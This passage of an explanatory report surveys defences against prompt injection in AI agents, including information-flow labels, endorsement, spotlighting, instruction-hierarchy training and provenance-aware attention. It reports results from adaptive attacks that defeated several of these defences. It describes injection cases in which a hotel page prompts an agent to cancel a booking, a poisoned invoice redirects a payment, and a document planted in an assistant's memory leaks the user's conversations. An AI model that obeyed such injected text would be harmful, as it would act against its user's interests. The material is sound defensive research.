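The figure for shortcuts overstates their importance. Computer Weekly reported that containers and shortcuts together rose from about 70 campaigns to nearly 200, so shortcuts must have started at about 11 or fewer.

ISO files were popular because Microsoft had not yet fixed the propagation failure. The mark stayed on the disk image, so Office treated a document inside it as a local file. A disk image could also deliver a program directly, without a macro. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre described the same changes in a June 2022 advisory (NCSC Ireland, 2022), with criminals moving to disk images, shortcuts and HTML smuggling, in which a web page attached to an email assembles a malicious file on the victim's computer.

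Proofpoint's researchers told CyberScoop that prominent criminal groups used ISO files much less after Microsoft fixed the ISO problem in November 2022. In 2023, ISO files made up only 3% of the archives and disk images that IBM X-Force saw delivering malware. IBM attributes this mainly to better email filtering, since there are few legitimate reasons to email a disk image. Microsoft's fix and better filtering may both have contributed, and neither company's data can separate their effects.

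Other replacements were also short-lived. Several groups sent malicious OneNote files in early 2023 and mostly stopped after March, around the time Microsoft began blocking dangerous files embedded in them. HTML smuggling fell by 96% over the year. Attackers moved on to links, either in the email itself or in an attached PDF. Filters cannot block all links because so much ordinary mail contains them. Attackers also returned to a flaw in Office's equation editor that Microsoft had patched in 2017. It became the most commonly exploited flaw in the malicious email that IBM saw in 2023.

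Neither company counted successful infections, so their figures don't show how many fewer people were successfully attacked. They do show that criminals abandoned a method that had worked for years and had to keep changing its replacements, which presumably took time and money. The equivalent for an AI agent would be attackers looking for another tool that can send data out after an effective check is placed on sending email.

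### Defaults, removal and approval

Before Microsoft blocked macros in files from the internet by default, organisations could already set a policy to do so, and Microsoft recommended it as part of its security baseline. Criminals still ran hundreds of macro campaigns a year, and gave up on macros only when blocking became the default. 7-Zip's optional setting and Apple's reply to Unit 42 have the same weakness, because protection that depends on each user or developer choosing it leaves many targets unprotected.

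Both tags are easy to remove, but Microsoft doesn't count deleting the quarantine attribute as a true Gatekeeper bypass, because an attacker who can do it is already running code on the machine. That reasoning works for files but would be risky for an agent, because injected text can influence a model without running any code. If the model can change its own labels, an attacker may only need to inject an instruction to change them.

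User approval has a mixed record. *Detecting and Mitigating the GateKeeper User Override on macOS*, a paper from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reports that many attackers had persuaded Mac users to bypass the warning by right-clicking an app. Apple removed this shortcut in 2024.

The macro figures give some support to Apple's decision to make the override longer. Office users could still unblock a file in a few clicks, and attackers could have put the instructions in the email. Most attackers changed the type of file instead, which suggests that the extra steps would have lost them too many victims. But attackers had easy alternatives at the time, and without them might have put more effort into coaching users.

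## What information-flow theory says a tag must do inside an agent

An archive program can copy the archive's tag onto each file it unpacks, because each file comes from a single archive. An agent's summary may draw on a web page, the user's notes and an earlier conversation, so there is no single tag to copy. Computer scientists began working on this kind of problem in the 1970s, under the name information-flow control, to stop military computers from leaking secrets. They gave each piece of data a label, worked out how to label whatever a program computes from it, and checked the label before the data went anywhere sensitive.

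### The lattice and the merge rule

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) set out the basic theory. Its model has a set of security classes, such as "secret" and "unclassified", and a relation that specifies which classes may flow into which. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that the relation forbids. Denning defines information as flowing from object a to object b whenever a affects the value of b, even if a is not copied into b.

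If data may move from class A to B and from B to C, it must also be allowed to move directly from A to C. Otherwise, a program could do in two steps what it may not do in one. When a program combines data from two classes, the result needs a class that both could flow into. Denning uses the lowest such class, called the join. She shows that classes with these properties form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two members have a join and a greatest lower bound.

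In one of her examples, the classes are sets of record types. A result computed from medical and financial records belongs to the class {medical, financial}, and may flow only into objects whose class includes both. An origin tag can likewise be a set of sources that grows as an agent reads more pages.

Denning was concerned with secrets, but the same methods can protect a system from bad inputs. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003), a survey of three decades of research, credits this observation to Biba. Confidentiality means keeping information away from the wrong destinations, and integrity means keeping out information from the wrong sources. Prompt injection is an integrity problem, and it also becomes a confidentiality problem if the hijacked agent sends out private data.

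Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe the simplest integrity lattice for agents. It has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, with the order T ⊑ U. The symbol ⊑ means "may flow to". Trusted data may go anywhere that untrusted data may go, but not the other way round. The join, written ⊔, works as follows:

- T ⊔ T = T
- T ⊔ U = U
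- U ⊔ U = U

Under the conservative merge rule, if a model produces z from x and y, z gets the label ℓz = ℓx ⊔ ℓy. The output takes the least trusted label among its inputs.

The gate checks each tool call's labels against a policy. The call has a label ℓ for the context in which the model chose to make it, and a label ℓi for each argument. The policy sets a limit πf for the tool and πi for each argument, and the harness permits the call only if ℓ ⊑ πf and every ℓi ⊑ πi. A tool that sends email might have a context limit of T. If the model has read an untrusted page, its context is labelled U, and the call fails because U may not flow to T. A weather lookup can have U for every limit, so its calls always pass.

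The label T means only that no untrusted source contributed. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that a system can damage its own data without outside interference, by computing it incorrectly. For example, an agent that has read only its user's words can still email the wrong person.

### When a trusted process reads something untrusted

Biba worked out his model in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. It compares several policies for a running program that wants to read data less trustworthy than itself. Three of them have close equivalents in agent design:

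| Policy | What happens on reading less trusted data | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Low-water mark | The program's own level drops to match the data | The agent loses access to risky tools after it reads a web page |
| Strict integrity | The system forbids the read | The main model never sees the page, and an isolated model reads it instead |
| Ring | The program reads the data and keeps its level | The agent keeps all its tools, and its developers rely on training to make it ignore injections |

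Biba's levels put the most trusted data at the top, so the low-water-mark rule uses a minimum where the two-label lattice uses a join. When a program s reads an object o, the program's level becomes min(level of s, level of o). It may then modify only objects at or below that level. MITRE's report proves that under this rule no chain of reads and writes can move information to a higher level.

The ring policy has no such guarantee. The system stops a program from writing to anything above its own level, but the program itself has to validate what it reads. The report assumes that someone will verify that the program does this properly, which nobody can yet do for a language model.

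The low-water mark has a practical fault, which the report calls "rather disagreeable behavior". A program that reads less trusted data can lose the ability to modify files it needs, and it can recover only by restarting. For an agent, restarting means clearing the context window and losing whatever it had worked out.

### Explicit and implicit flow

Data can affect a result in two ways, which Denning calls explicit and implicit flow. In an explicit flow, a program copies the data or computes a new value from it. In an implicit flow, the data determines which instructions run. This four-line program contains both:

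```
page := fetch(supplier)
overdue := false
if page contains "final notice" then overdue := true
if overdue then email(manager, "Please pay today")
```

The first line is an explicit flow from the supplier's website into the variable `page`, which gets the label U. The developer wrote the message and chose the recipient, so no text from the website enters the email. But `page` determines whether the email is sent, so information flows implicitly from `page` to `overdue` and then to the email, and anyone who can edit the supplier's page can trigger the email.

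Software that tracked only copied text would label overdue as trusted, since the word "true" comes from the program. Fenton, whose work Denning discusses, addressed this by giving a label to the program counter, which records where the program is in its code. When the program enters a branch that depends on untrusted data, the counter becomes untrusted too, and so does anything the program assigns inside the branch.

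This still misses the case where the page doesn't contain "final notice". The assignment in the third line then never runs, so the variable stays false and keeps the label T, even though the page determined that value too. A later line that archived the bill whenever overdue was false would then count as trusted. Denning uses a program of Fenton's to demonstrate the problem, and Garby, Gordon and Sands found the same gap in how CaMeL tracks secrets (*The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026). Labels computed while a program runs reflect only the path it took. Denning's solution was to have the compiler insert the missing label updates, since it can examine both branches before the program runs.

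A compiler can't do this for an ordinary agent, because nobody writes out the agent's possible choices as branches. Suppose a user asks an agent to deal with a bill, and the agent has one tool for paying bills and another for disputing them. It reads the supplier's page and picks the payment tool. Even if every argument in the call came from the user's own records, the page determined which tool the agent used.

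The label on the context covers this case and is the agent's equivalent of Fenton's program counter. Once the context is untrusted, every later choice of tool is untrusted too, including choices the page did not influence. Denning describes a 1970s design, Rotenberg's Privacy Restriction Processor, that likewise combined the labels of everything a process had read. A context label still does not catch omissions, because if a page persuades an agent not to send a warning, no tool call reaches the gate.

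### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined the goal of such systems without mentioning labels at all. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Let w be any sequence of commands from all the users, and let w∖G be the same sequence with the commands from group G deleted. Write view(u, w) for what user u sees at the end. Group G does not interfere with group H if, for every sequence w and every user u in H,

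view(u, w) = view(u, w∖G)

For an agent, G is the people who write untrusted pages, and H is the people and systems that the agent's consequential actions affect. Deleting everything G wrote should then leave those actions unchanged. A language model's output is usually partly random, so two runs can differ even with identical inputs. Garby and colleagues therefore use a version of the definition that compares the probabilities of outcomes. They prove that it holds for every program in a small language they designed for writing agents, including agents that generate and run code, and they checked the proof by computer. Like most such guarantees, theirs allows some information to leak through whether a program finishes.

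Such a guarantee covers only what the system tracks. CaMeL's tracking runs inside an ordinary retry loop that doesn't track labels. Garby and colleagues show that an attacker could use the loop to extract a secret one bit at a time, by rerunning an attempt and noting whether the security check blocked it. A harness has many such pieces of code around the model, and any of them could undo the labelling.

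Noninterference is also too strict for most real work, so useful systems need controlled exceptions to it. If a user asks an agent to look up a price and email it to a colleague, the email has to change when the price does. Sabelfeld and Myers give the example of a password checker, whose answer necessarily depends on the secret password.

### From a web page to an email

A two-day example shows the difference between conservative merging and tracking copied text. Suppose a user is planning a team trip. On the first day, the agent fetches the Harbour Hotel's website and summarises it together with the user's notes, which mention a provisional booking at the Station Hotel. The Harbour's page advises visitors to cancel any other reservations before they enquire. The model turns this into a task in the summary, "Release the rooms at the Station Hotel", and the agent saves the summary. The next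 day, in a new conversation, the user asks the agent to write the emails that the summary calls for. The agent drafts a cancellation, takes the Station Hotel's address from the user's contacts and tries to send it.

| Step | What goes into it | Conservative merge | Following copied text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the page | Harbour Hotel's website | U | U |
| Write the summary | Request (T), notes (T), page (U) | T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U | T |
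| Save the summary | Summary | U | T |
| Open it next day | New request (T), summary | T ⊔ U = U | T |
| Draft the email | Context, address from contacts (T) | U | T |
| Send the email (limit T) | The tool call | U may not flow to T, so the harness blocks the call or asks the user | T may flow to T, so the email goes out |

The second method fails when the model writes the summary. The model rewords the advice, so a search for copied text finds no match with the page. Every label after that is wrong, and the gate allows a cancellation that a rival hotel prompted. Searching for copied text would have caught an email address taken from the page, but this attack doesn't need one.

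Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, argue that tracking for agents has to cover copied content, changes of wording, influence on decisions, and memory that lasts between sessions. The hotel example involves all of these. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a privacy paper, relies on conservative tracking for a similar reason. Its checker receives every record that could have contributed to a message, so it can look for paraphrases and coded references as well as exact matches.

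Conservative merging works in this example only if the harness saves the label with the summary. Denning describes the same weakness in early systems that raised a process's label as it read but discarded the label when the process ended. A second process could then read the data the first had left and treat it as clean. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep its details, and on Tuesday to pay it. An attacker has put their own account number in the invoice. The agent copies the number exactly, so even the simpler method would catch it if the label lasts until Tuesday. Girrens and Wang's system stores each result with its label and restores the label when a later task uses the result.

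The user's notes are private, which is a separate issue. Kolluri and colleagues label private data with the set of people who may read it, and merge two labels by keeping only the people in both sets. If the user and a colleague, Ana, may read the notes, and anyone may read the page, then only the user and Ana may read the summary. For tools that send data out, their policy permits a call if the context is trusted or every recipient may read the data. An email to Ana about the trip would pass, but the cancellation would still fail because the Station Hotel is not among the permitted readers. This looser rule blocks fewer useful actions, but an injected page could still cause the agent to send Ana something false.

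Conservative merging marks the whole summary as untrusted, including the sentences that came entirely from the user's notes. If the agent adds the summary to the notes file, the file becomes untrusted, and so does the context of every later task that opens it. Sabelfeld and Myers call this label creep. Labels only become more restrictive, until they are too restrictive for the data's intended use. They conclude that label creep made systems that compute labels at run time impractical for general use.

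### Where the file analogy breaks

A copied or unpacked file comes from one file, but a model's output may depend on anything in its context window, and the harness has no record of which parts influenced it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that, for now, the only safe assumption is that the output carries the labels of all the inputs. The harness's designer also has to decide how finely to label those inputs. The paper suggests labelling each message separately, or labelling text by the website it came from, although one website can contain text from many authors.

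Programs and text also differ in when they become dangerous. Biba's report treats running a program as a form of reading, because a processor has to read instructions to carry them out. A language model can also start following instructions in a text as it reads them, so there is no first launch at which to check the text, and the check has to happen at the tool call.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) gives an example of such a gate. A program fetches a page from phony.com, and the program's label changes to record phony.com's influence. When the program then tries to write somewhere that accepts only the user's influence, the write fails with an error. This gate checks the label of the program that read the page, whereas macOS checks the tag on the file it is about to open.

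Saving to memory needs a check as well. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists changes to stored data among the actions a gate should cover, along with file access, commands and network traffic. It describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS in which an untrusted document planted instructions in the app's long-term memory. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. A gate on outgoing messages alone might have stopped the leak, but the instructions would have remained in memory.

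Web browsers are a closer comparison than file quarantine in one respect, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025). A web page can load new scripts while it runs, much as an agent picks up new instructions while it works. Users often want this, as when an agent summarising a bug report finds that the report depends on another and decides to read both. A browser can usually identify the address each script came from, and it can restrict what the script can reach. Agents mostly lack both protections, because it is hard to establish where an instruction came from and nothing reliably limits its effect on the model.

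The analogy also fails at the approval step. Apple can scan and notarise a finished program, but no comparable scan can clear a paragraph, because a paragraph's effect depends on who reads it and what they can do. "Cancel other reservations before you enquire" is ordinary advice to a person, but it can do damage when the reader is an agent with access to email. A digital signature can prove who wrote a paragraph but, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes, not whether it is safe or correct.

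### Endorsement

Raising a text's label from U to T is called endorsement. Since no scan can clear text in advance, endorsement takes a deliberate decision by a person, or a rule that a person has set. Kolluri and colleagues compare it with approving each tool call separately. Suppose a harmless email lists ten tasks, each of which needs a tool that requires a trusted context. Without endorsement, reading the email makes the agent's context untrusted, and the user has to approve ten calls. With endorsement, the user approves the email once and the agent completes all ten tasks on its own.

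In this design, the agent asks for endorsement before the main model reads the text, so the text can't influence how the model words the request. The risk is that one decision now covers ten actions. If the email hides an extra item in white text on a white background, the user may endorse the list they can see while the model receives the longer one. To prevent this, the user would need to see the same plain text as the model.

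Rules can do some of this work. A harness might accept a price from an untrusted page if it is a number within an expected range, which leaves little room for an instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation from a known maintainer might justify a more permissive label, as long as a policy authorises the exception and the gate still checks each action. A rule is more consistent than a tired user, but whoever writes it has to anticipate what an attacker could do within its limits, such as supplying a false price that falls within the expected range.

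Exceptions also need to be visible. Garby and colleagues object to systems that leave some flows untracked for convenience, because a reviewer looking at a run can't tell an intended exception from a leak. Their language instead has an explicit "endorse" command, so an auditor can find every place where a program raises a label. Using this command doesn't weaken the separate guarantee about secrets.

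Kolluri and colleagues decided against an equivalent command for secrets, known as declassification. They prefer to have the user approve each release, because whether revealing a secret is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

### Graded labels

Endorsement relaxes labels after the harness has computed them. Computing more precise labels in the first place would also reduce label creep, but that requires knowing which inputs affected an output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label propagation through language models an open problem. An analyst can follow a value from one variable to the next in conventional software, but a language model combines all its input tokens in the same computation, which leaves no comparable path.

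The paper outlines three possible approaches. One is to replace the binary T or U label with a graded one that estimates how much of an output's information came from each input. Another is to test for influence by removing or altering some inputs and measuring how the model's likely actions change. The most ambitious is to study the model's internal workings, build a simpler algorithm that describes them faithfully, and track labels through that algorithm.

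The removal test would work well in the hotel example. Without the Harbour Hotel's page, nothing would prompt the model to cancel the other booking, so the cancellation would very probably disappear from its output. A task that came entirely from the user's notes would remain, and the harness could label it as trusted. But the test needs extra runs of the model, and each must be repeated several times because outputs vary by chance. It would also have to remove all the untrusted pages together. If two pages contained the same instruction, removing only one would change nothing, so both would appear harmless.

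Graded labels have a longer history in work on secrets. Sabelfeld and Myers describe a program that compares a guess with a four-digit PIN. Its answer always reveals something, but a single guess has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. A system might accept leaks below some threshold. A threshold makes less sense for integrity, because a small influence can do great harm. For example, a single bit of information can determine whether an agent keeps or cancels a booking. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracking what agents do, makes the related point that a source can cause unsafe behaviour even when its content never appears in the result.

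An attacker would also try to keep the estimated influence of a page below any threshold. With conservative merging, making an instruction subtle doesn't help the attacker, because the label depends only on whether the model read the page. With an influence estimate, the attacker can test pages against it, and an estimate that is accurate for ordinary pages may be badly wrong for a page written to fool it. Graded labels could still help decide when to ask the user. But a harness that allowed a payment because the estimated influence was low would be relying on a prediction about the model's behaviour, much as it does when it relies on training to resist injections.

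## Experiments on marking untrusted text inside the prompt

A harness can mark each input with its source before passing it to the model. Researchers hope the model will then treat untrusted text as material to read, not as instructions to follow. They first put these marks in the text and later in the numbers a model computes from the text, but in every version only the model acts on them.

### Spotlighting

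Researchers at Microsoft called the simplest approach spotlighting. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested three ways to mark an untrusted document before a model reads it:

- **Delimiting** puts a symbol before the document and another after it.
- **Datamarking** replaces every space with a symbol, so that a line from a council's page becomes "Garden^waste^costs^£52^a^year".
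- **Encoding** converts the whole document into a code such as base64, which represents text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The model decodes it while doing the task.

In each case, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) explains the mark and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

Delimiting marks only the start and end of the document, and attackers can forge the symbols it uses. Datamarking repeats a mark at every word, so the middle of a long document is marked too. Hines and colleagues suggest using a character that Unicode reserves for private use. Ordinary text should not contain this character, and the harness can delete any copies before adding its own.

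The test used 1,000 generated documents, each with a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, followed the instruction in roughly 50% to 60% of cases when it had no defence. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference, and delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% for summarising and 8.0% for answering questions, and encoding reduced it to 0.0% and 1.8% respectively.

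Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language benchmarks. Encoding lowered them sharply because the model made mistakes when decoding the text, though GPT-4, a stronger model, handled encoded text well on most of the benchmarks.

These results suggest that the models had learned to recognise the document's origin, but the marks may simply have disrupted the attacker's text, which would work whether or not the models understood them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version in which Google inserted a marker after every eight characters of an email. Google's researchers found that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack phrases, which made the model less likely to react to them. They expected it to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

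### Training a model to respect the marks

Developers can train a model to respect a mark as well as instruct it to do so in the system prompt. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ranked messages by role, with the developer's system message first, the user's messages second and tool results last. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example.

The team used the first kind of training example to teach the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit with the higher-ranked ones. They split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, put the parts in messages of different ranks and trained the model to fulfill the whole request. The second kind contained conflicts, and the team trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. For web pages, they used reinforcement learning to train a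 second model to write injections, rewarding it whenever it confused the first. They then trained the first model to give the answer it would have given without the injection.

Robustness improved by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data, such as injections through tools other than the browser. Training also worked much better than a system message that explained the same ranking. The trained model did worse on two tests of harmless requests designed to resemble attacks or probe its instructions. Wallace and colleagues thought powerful attacks would probably still succeed.

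To keep the task simple, the researchers treated every instruction on a web page as one to ignore. This rule would stop an agent from following a bug report's pointer to a second report, even when the user wanted it to.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) uses only two categories, prompt and data. It reserves special tokens to separate them, and a filter deletes those tokens from incoming data so that an attacker can't forge them. StruQ trains the model to answer the original task, both on ordinary examples and on examples with an extra instruction hidden in the data. On Llama, an open model, it reduced the success rate of every handwritten attack to below 2%. GCG, an automated attack that uses a model's gradients to choose tokens, still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%.

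StruQ's successor, SecAlign, also shows the model which answer to avoid. As Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, explain, raising the probability of one good answer does little to lower the probability of a particular bad one, because a language model has so many possible outputs. To build each example, they take a task from a public dataset and add the instruction from another, randomly chosen task to its data. The preferred answer, y_w, responds to the original task, while the rejected answer, y_l, responds to the added instruction. Both answers are already in the dataset, so nobody has to write new ones. Training then minimises this loss, where x is the full input:

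L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Comparing both probabilities with the original model's discourages changes that would damage the trained model's other abilities.

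The strongest attacks in the team's tests succeeded 89% of the time against an undefended Mistral model and 97% against an undefended Llama 3. With StruQ the rates were 27% and 45%, and with SecAlign they were 1% and 8%. SecAlign did not lower scores on a general test of helpfulness.

Later work has extended these methods. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) builds preference pairs from conflicting text-processing instructions and runs Python programs to produce both answers in each pair. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains LLMs on a five-level hierarchy and penalises serious violations more than minor ones. It describes the hierarchy as a lattice in which tool results may not override the platform's safety rules. Denning's and Biba's models have the same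 structure but rely on a system to enforce the rules, whereas the LLM has only learned a tendency to follow them.

Training a model to trust high-ranking roles also makes labelling errors more harmful. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that correct labelling has become a security requirement, because a model trained this way gives more influence to anything under a privileged role. If a harness moves text from a web page into a higher-ranked message, as can happen when it condenses a long conversation, the training gives any attacker's instructions in that text more influence.

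### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests used attacks that predated the defence, but a real attacker can study the defence first. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 published defences against attacks tailored to each one. Their automated methods generate an injection, try it on the defended system, score the result and use the score to improve the next one. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand.

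In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) attacked StruQ and SecAlign with full access to the models' weights, using a method that exploits the models' internal structure.

| Defence | Success of earlier attacks | Success of tailored attacks | Who tailored them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Meta SecAlign, a later version | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
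| SecAlign on Mistral | 1% | 75% | Pandya and colleagues |
| SecAlign on Llama 3 | 8% | 57% | Pandya and colleagues |

The first two rows come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated tasks with tools such as email. StruQ isn't in the table because Nasr and colleagues give no percentage for it, but their attack succeeded in every case they tried. Most of their automated attacks on the trained defences imitated a system message. StruQ's filter, which removes reserved tokens, can't remove ordinary sentences that sound official.

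Nasr and colleagues describe the spotlighting defence as special delimiter tokens plus an instruction. This resembles delimiting, the variant that Hines and colleagues advised against, so the spotlighting result is weaker evidence about datamarking and encoding.

The tailored attacks also assume more access and computing power than most attackers have. Pandya and colleagues needed the model's weights, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. Someone who emails a stranger's agent may never find out whether the attack worked, which makes it hard to improve the next one. But the competitors had limited information and feedback too, and together they broke every defence they faced, with 265 successful attacks on spotlighting alone.

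### Marks added to every token

In a long document, delimiters and role markers can be thousands of words apart. Some researchers have instead attached the mark to each token's embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent the token. A standard model starts with the same embedding for "cancel" whether the user or a hotel's website wrote it.

*Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a second list of numbers to each token's embedding to mark the token's source. The model learns four such lists during training, one each for system messages, user messages, outside data and its own output. The harness supplies each token's category separately from the text, so nothing written on a web page can change it. Wu and colleagues report that robustness to attacks rose by up to 15.75% on one benchmark and 18.68% on another.

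Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) could not reproduce that benefit when they compared segment embeddings with their own method in *ASIDE*. Their method rotates the embeddings of data tokens instead of adding to them. It groups the numbers in each embedding into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane and turns it by 90 degrees. The rotation is fixed, so the model only has to learn how to use it. They trained six open models in three versions each, using ASIDE, segment embeddings or a standard design with special separator tokens. The training used ordinary tasks and included no examples of attacks.

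ASIDE reduced the average attack success rate across the six models from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injections and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. Segment embeddings did little or no better than separator tokens. The benefit of ASIDE varied widely between models. On the second set, the rate fell from 47.0% to 8.1% for Qwen3 8B but only from 44.3% to 43.7% for Llama 2 7B.

Zverev and colleagues investigated why the two designs differ by training a simple classifier to tell instruction tokens from data tokens using Llama 3.1's internal activations. The classifier was perfectly accurate at the first layer with both designs. Its accuracy with segment embeddings dropped in later layers to about that of the standard design, so the added signal had faded, while the rotation remained easier to detect throughout.

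The ASIDE paper also tested whether the mark itself causes the protection. When injected words were given the embeddings of instructions, with the text unchanged, an ASIDE model obeyed them almost twice as often. The mark therefore makes obedience less likely but doesn't prevent it, since the model still obeyed some correctly marked injections.

### Provenance-Aware Transformers

*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) describes the most thorough attempt so far, the Provenance-Aware Transformer. (The transformer is the standard architecture for language models.) Besides marking untrusted text, the design limits how much of it reaches the rest of the model's computation. It works in three steps.

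First, the harness gives every token a ring number:

| Ring | Source |
|---|---|
| 0 | System prompt |
| 1 | The model's own earlier output |
| 2 | The user, and any other content the developer trusts |
| 3 | Untrusted content from outside |

Second, the model adds an origin embedding for the ring to the token's ordinary embedding:

x_i = E_token[t_i] + α · E_origin[r_i]

Here t_i is the token at position i, r_i is its ring, and α controls the strength of the origin signal. Training adjusts α from an initial value of 0.1. Without α, the layers that rescale the embeddings could weaken the signal, much as the segment embeddings faded in ASIDE's tests.

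The third step changes attention, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens. To update the token at position i, a standard model computes a score for the token itself and each earlier token, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes in information according to those weights. The new design adds a term to each score:

score(i, j) = (q_i · k_j) / √d + B[r_i, r_j]

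The first part is the standard score, which depends on the tokens' content. q_i and k_j are lists of numbers computed from the two tokens, and d is the length of each list. The second part, B, is a table of 16 numbers, one for each pair of rings. All the model's layers share this table. Before the second stage of training, it contains a large negative number, −δ, wherever a token from Ring 1 or 2 would draw on a token from Ring 3, and zero everywhere else. Training then adjusts these values. Zhang and colleagues don't give the value of δ, but a value of 10 would divide an untrusted token's weight by about 22,000 relative to the others.

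Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to work with ring labels on 105,000 ordinary examples of conversation, general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The second uses 60,200 examples, of which 24,079 contain an injection that the model has to ignore.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to four open models. The table shows attack success on PI-Attack, the largest of three test sets that differ in style from the training data. The last column shows how often another language model, acting as judge, rated the modified model's answers above the original model's on 805 general requests. A value of 50% means equal quality.

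| Model | No defence | Same training data, no origin components | Provenance-Aware | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 33.79% | 13.90% | 0.05% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.30% | 2.32% | 0.03% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.83% | 3.74% | 0.00% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.58% | 17.77% | 0.03% | 42.7% |

On the other two outside test sets, no attack succeeded against any of the four modified models. Three of the models roughly maintained or improved their original quality, while Mistral lost some. Training Llama 3 on the same data without the origin components gave a preference rate of 58.1%, about nine points higher than with them, though the paper describes the difference as within the margin of error.

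Most of the protection comes from the attention table. When Zhang and colleagues set it to zero in the finished Llama 3 model and left the origin embeddings in place, attacks on PI-Attack succeeded 77.80% of the time, far more often than against the original model. Skipping the first stage of training hardly affected security but lowered the preference rate for Llama 3 to 28.7%.

They also attacked the modified Llama 3 with full access to its weights. GCG succeeded 1.44% of the time, compared with 50.71% against the undefended model. A second attack, NeuralExec, fell from 48.44% to 1.56% in the results table, though the text gives a slightly lower figure. The GCG result is much better than StruQ's 58%, although the models and tests differ. But SecAlign also resisted GCG before Pandya and colleagues designed an attack around its internals, and the study included no attack designed around the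 attention table and no competition with human attackers.

A bigger problem is how the researchers assigned the labels. In the second-stage training data and the matching test set, they put only the planted instruction in Ring 3 and left the surrounding document in Ring 2, so the labels marked exactly where the injection was. A harness doesn't have that information about a real web page, and if it did, it could delete the injection.

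A real harness would have to put the whole page in Ring 3. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model would then suppress the legitimate content as well. On Saxton's council page, the model would lose the £52 price along with the hidden claim that the subscription was free. Their test of general quality doesn't measure this loss, because it uses ordinary requests rather than questions about untrusted documents. They suggest finer rings for different kinds of document, or weaker suppression combined with a detector.

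If δ were infinite, Ring 3 text could not affect the output. This would satisfy Goguen and Meseguer's definition of noninterference, but the agent would be unable to use the page it fetched. A smaller δ lets the model use the page's facts, but it also lets the page's instructions influence the model again. The table can't treat facts and instructions differently because it depends only on where the words came from.

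The design also relies on the system prompt coming before any untrusted text, since the table doesn't stop Ring 0 tokens from drawing on Ring 3. If a harness added a system message halfway through a task, information from an earlier web page could reach the model's answer through that message. The model's own summary of a page would count as Ring 1, so the design would no longer suppress any instruction that survived in the summary.

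### How far current models resist

Commercial developers have mostly relied on training, and their methods have improved since the first instruction hierarchy. Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when researchers generated new attacks against the current version of the model throughout training. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini this way in *IH-Challenge*.

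Each training task has a simple rule from a high-ranking role, such as answering in a particular format or keeping a PIN secret. An attacking model writes a lower-ranked message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, tries it out and revises it several times. GPT-5-Mini then gets a reward if a short program finds that its answer follows the rule. The training also includes harmless requests that look forbidden, and GPT-5-Mini gets no reward for refusing them.

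Guo and colleagues define the hierarchy precisely. Let C_i be the set of responses that satisfy the role at rank i, and let B_i be the set still allowed after considering the first i roles. Starting from all possible responses,

B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i, if any response is in both sets
B_i = B_(i−1), otherwise

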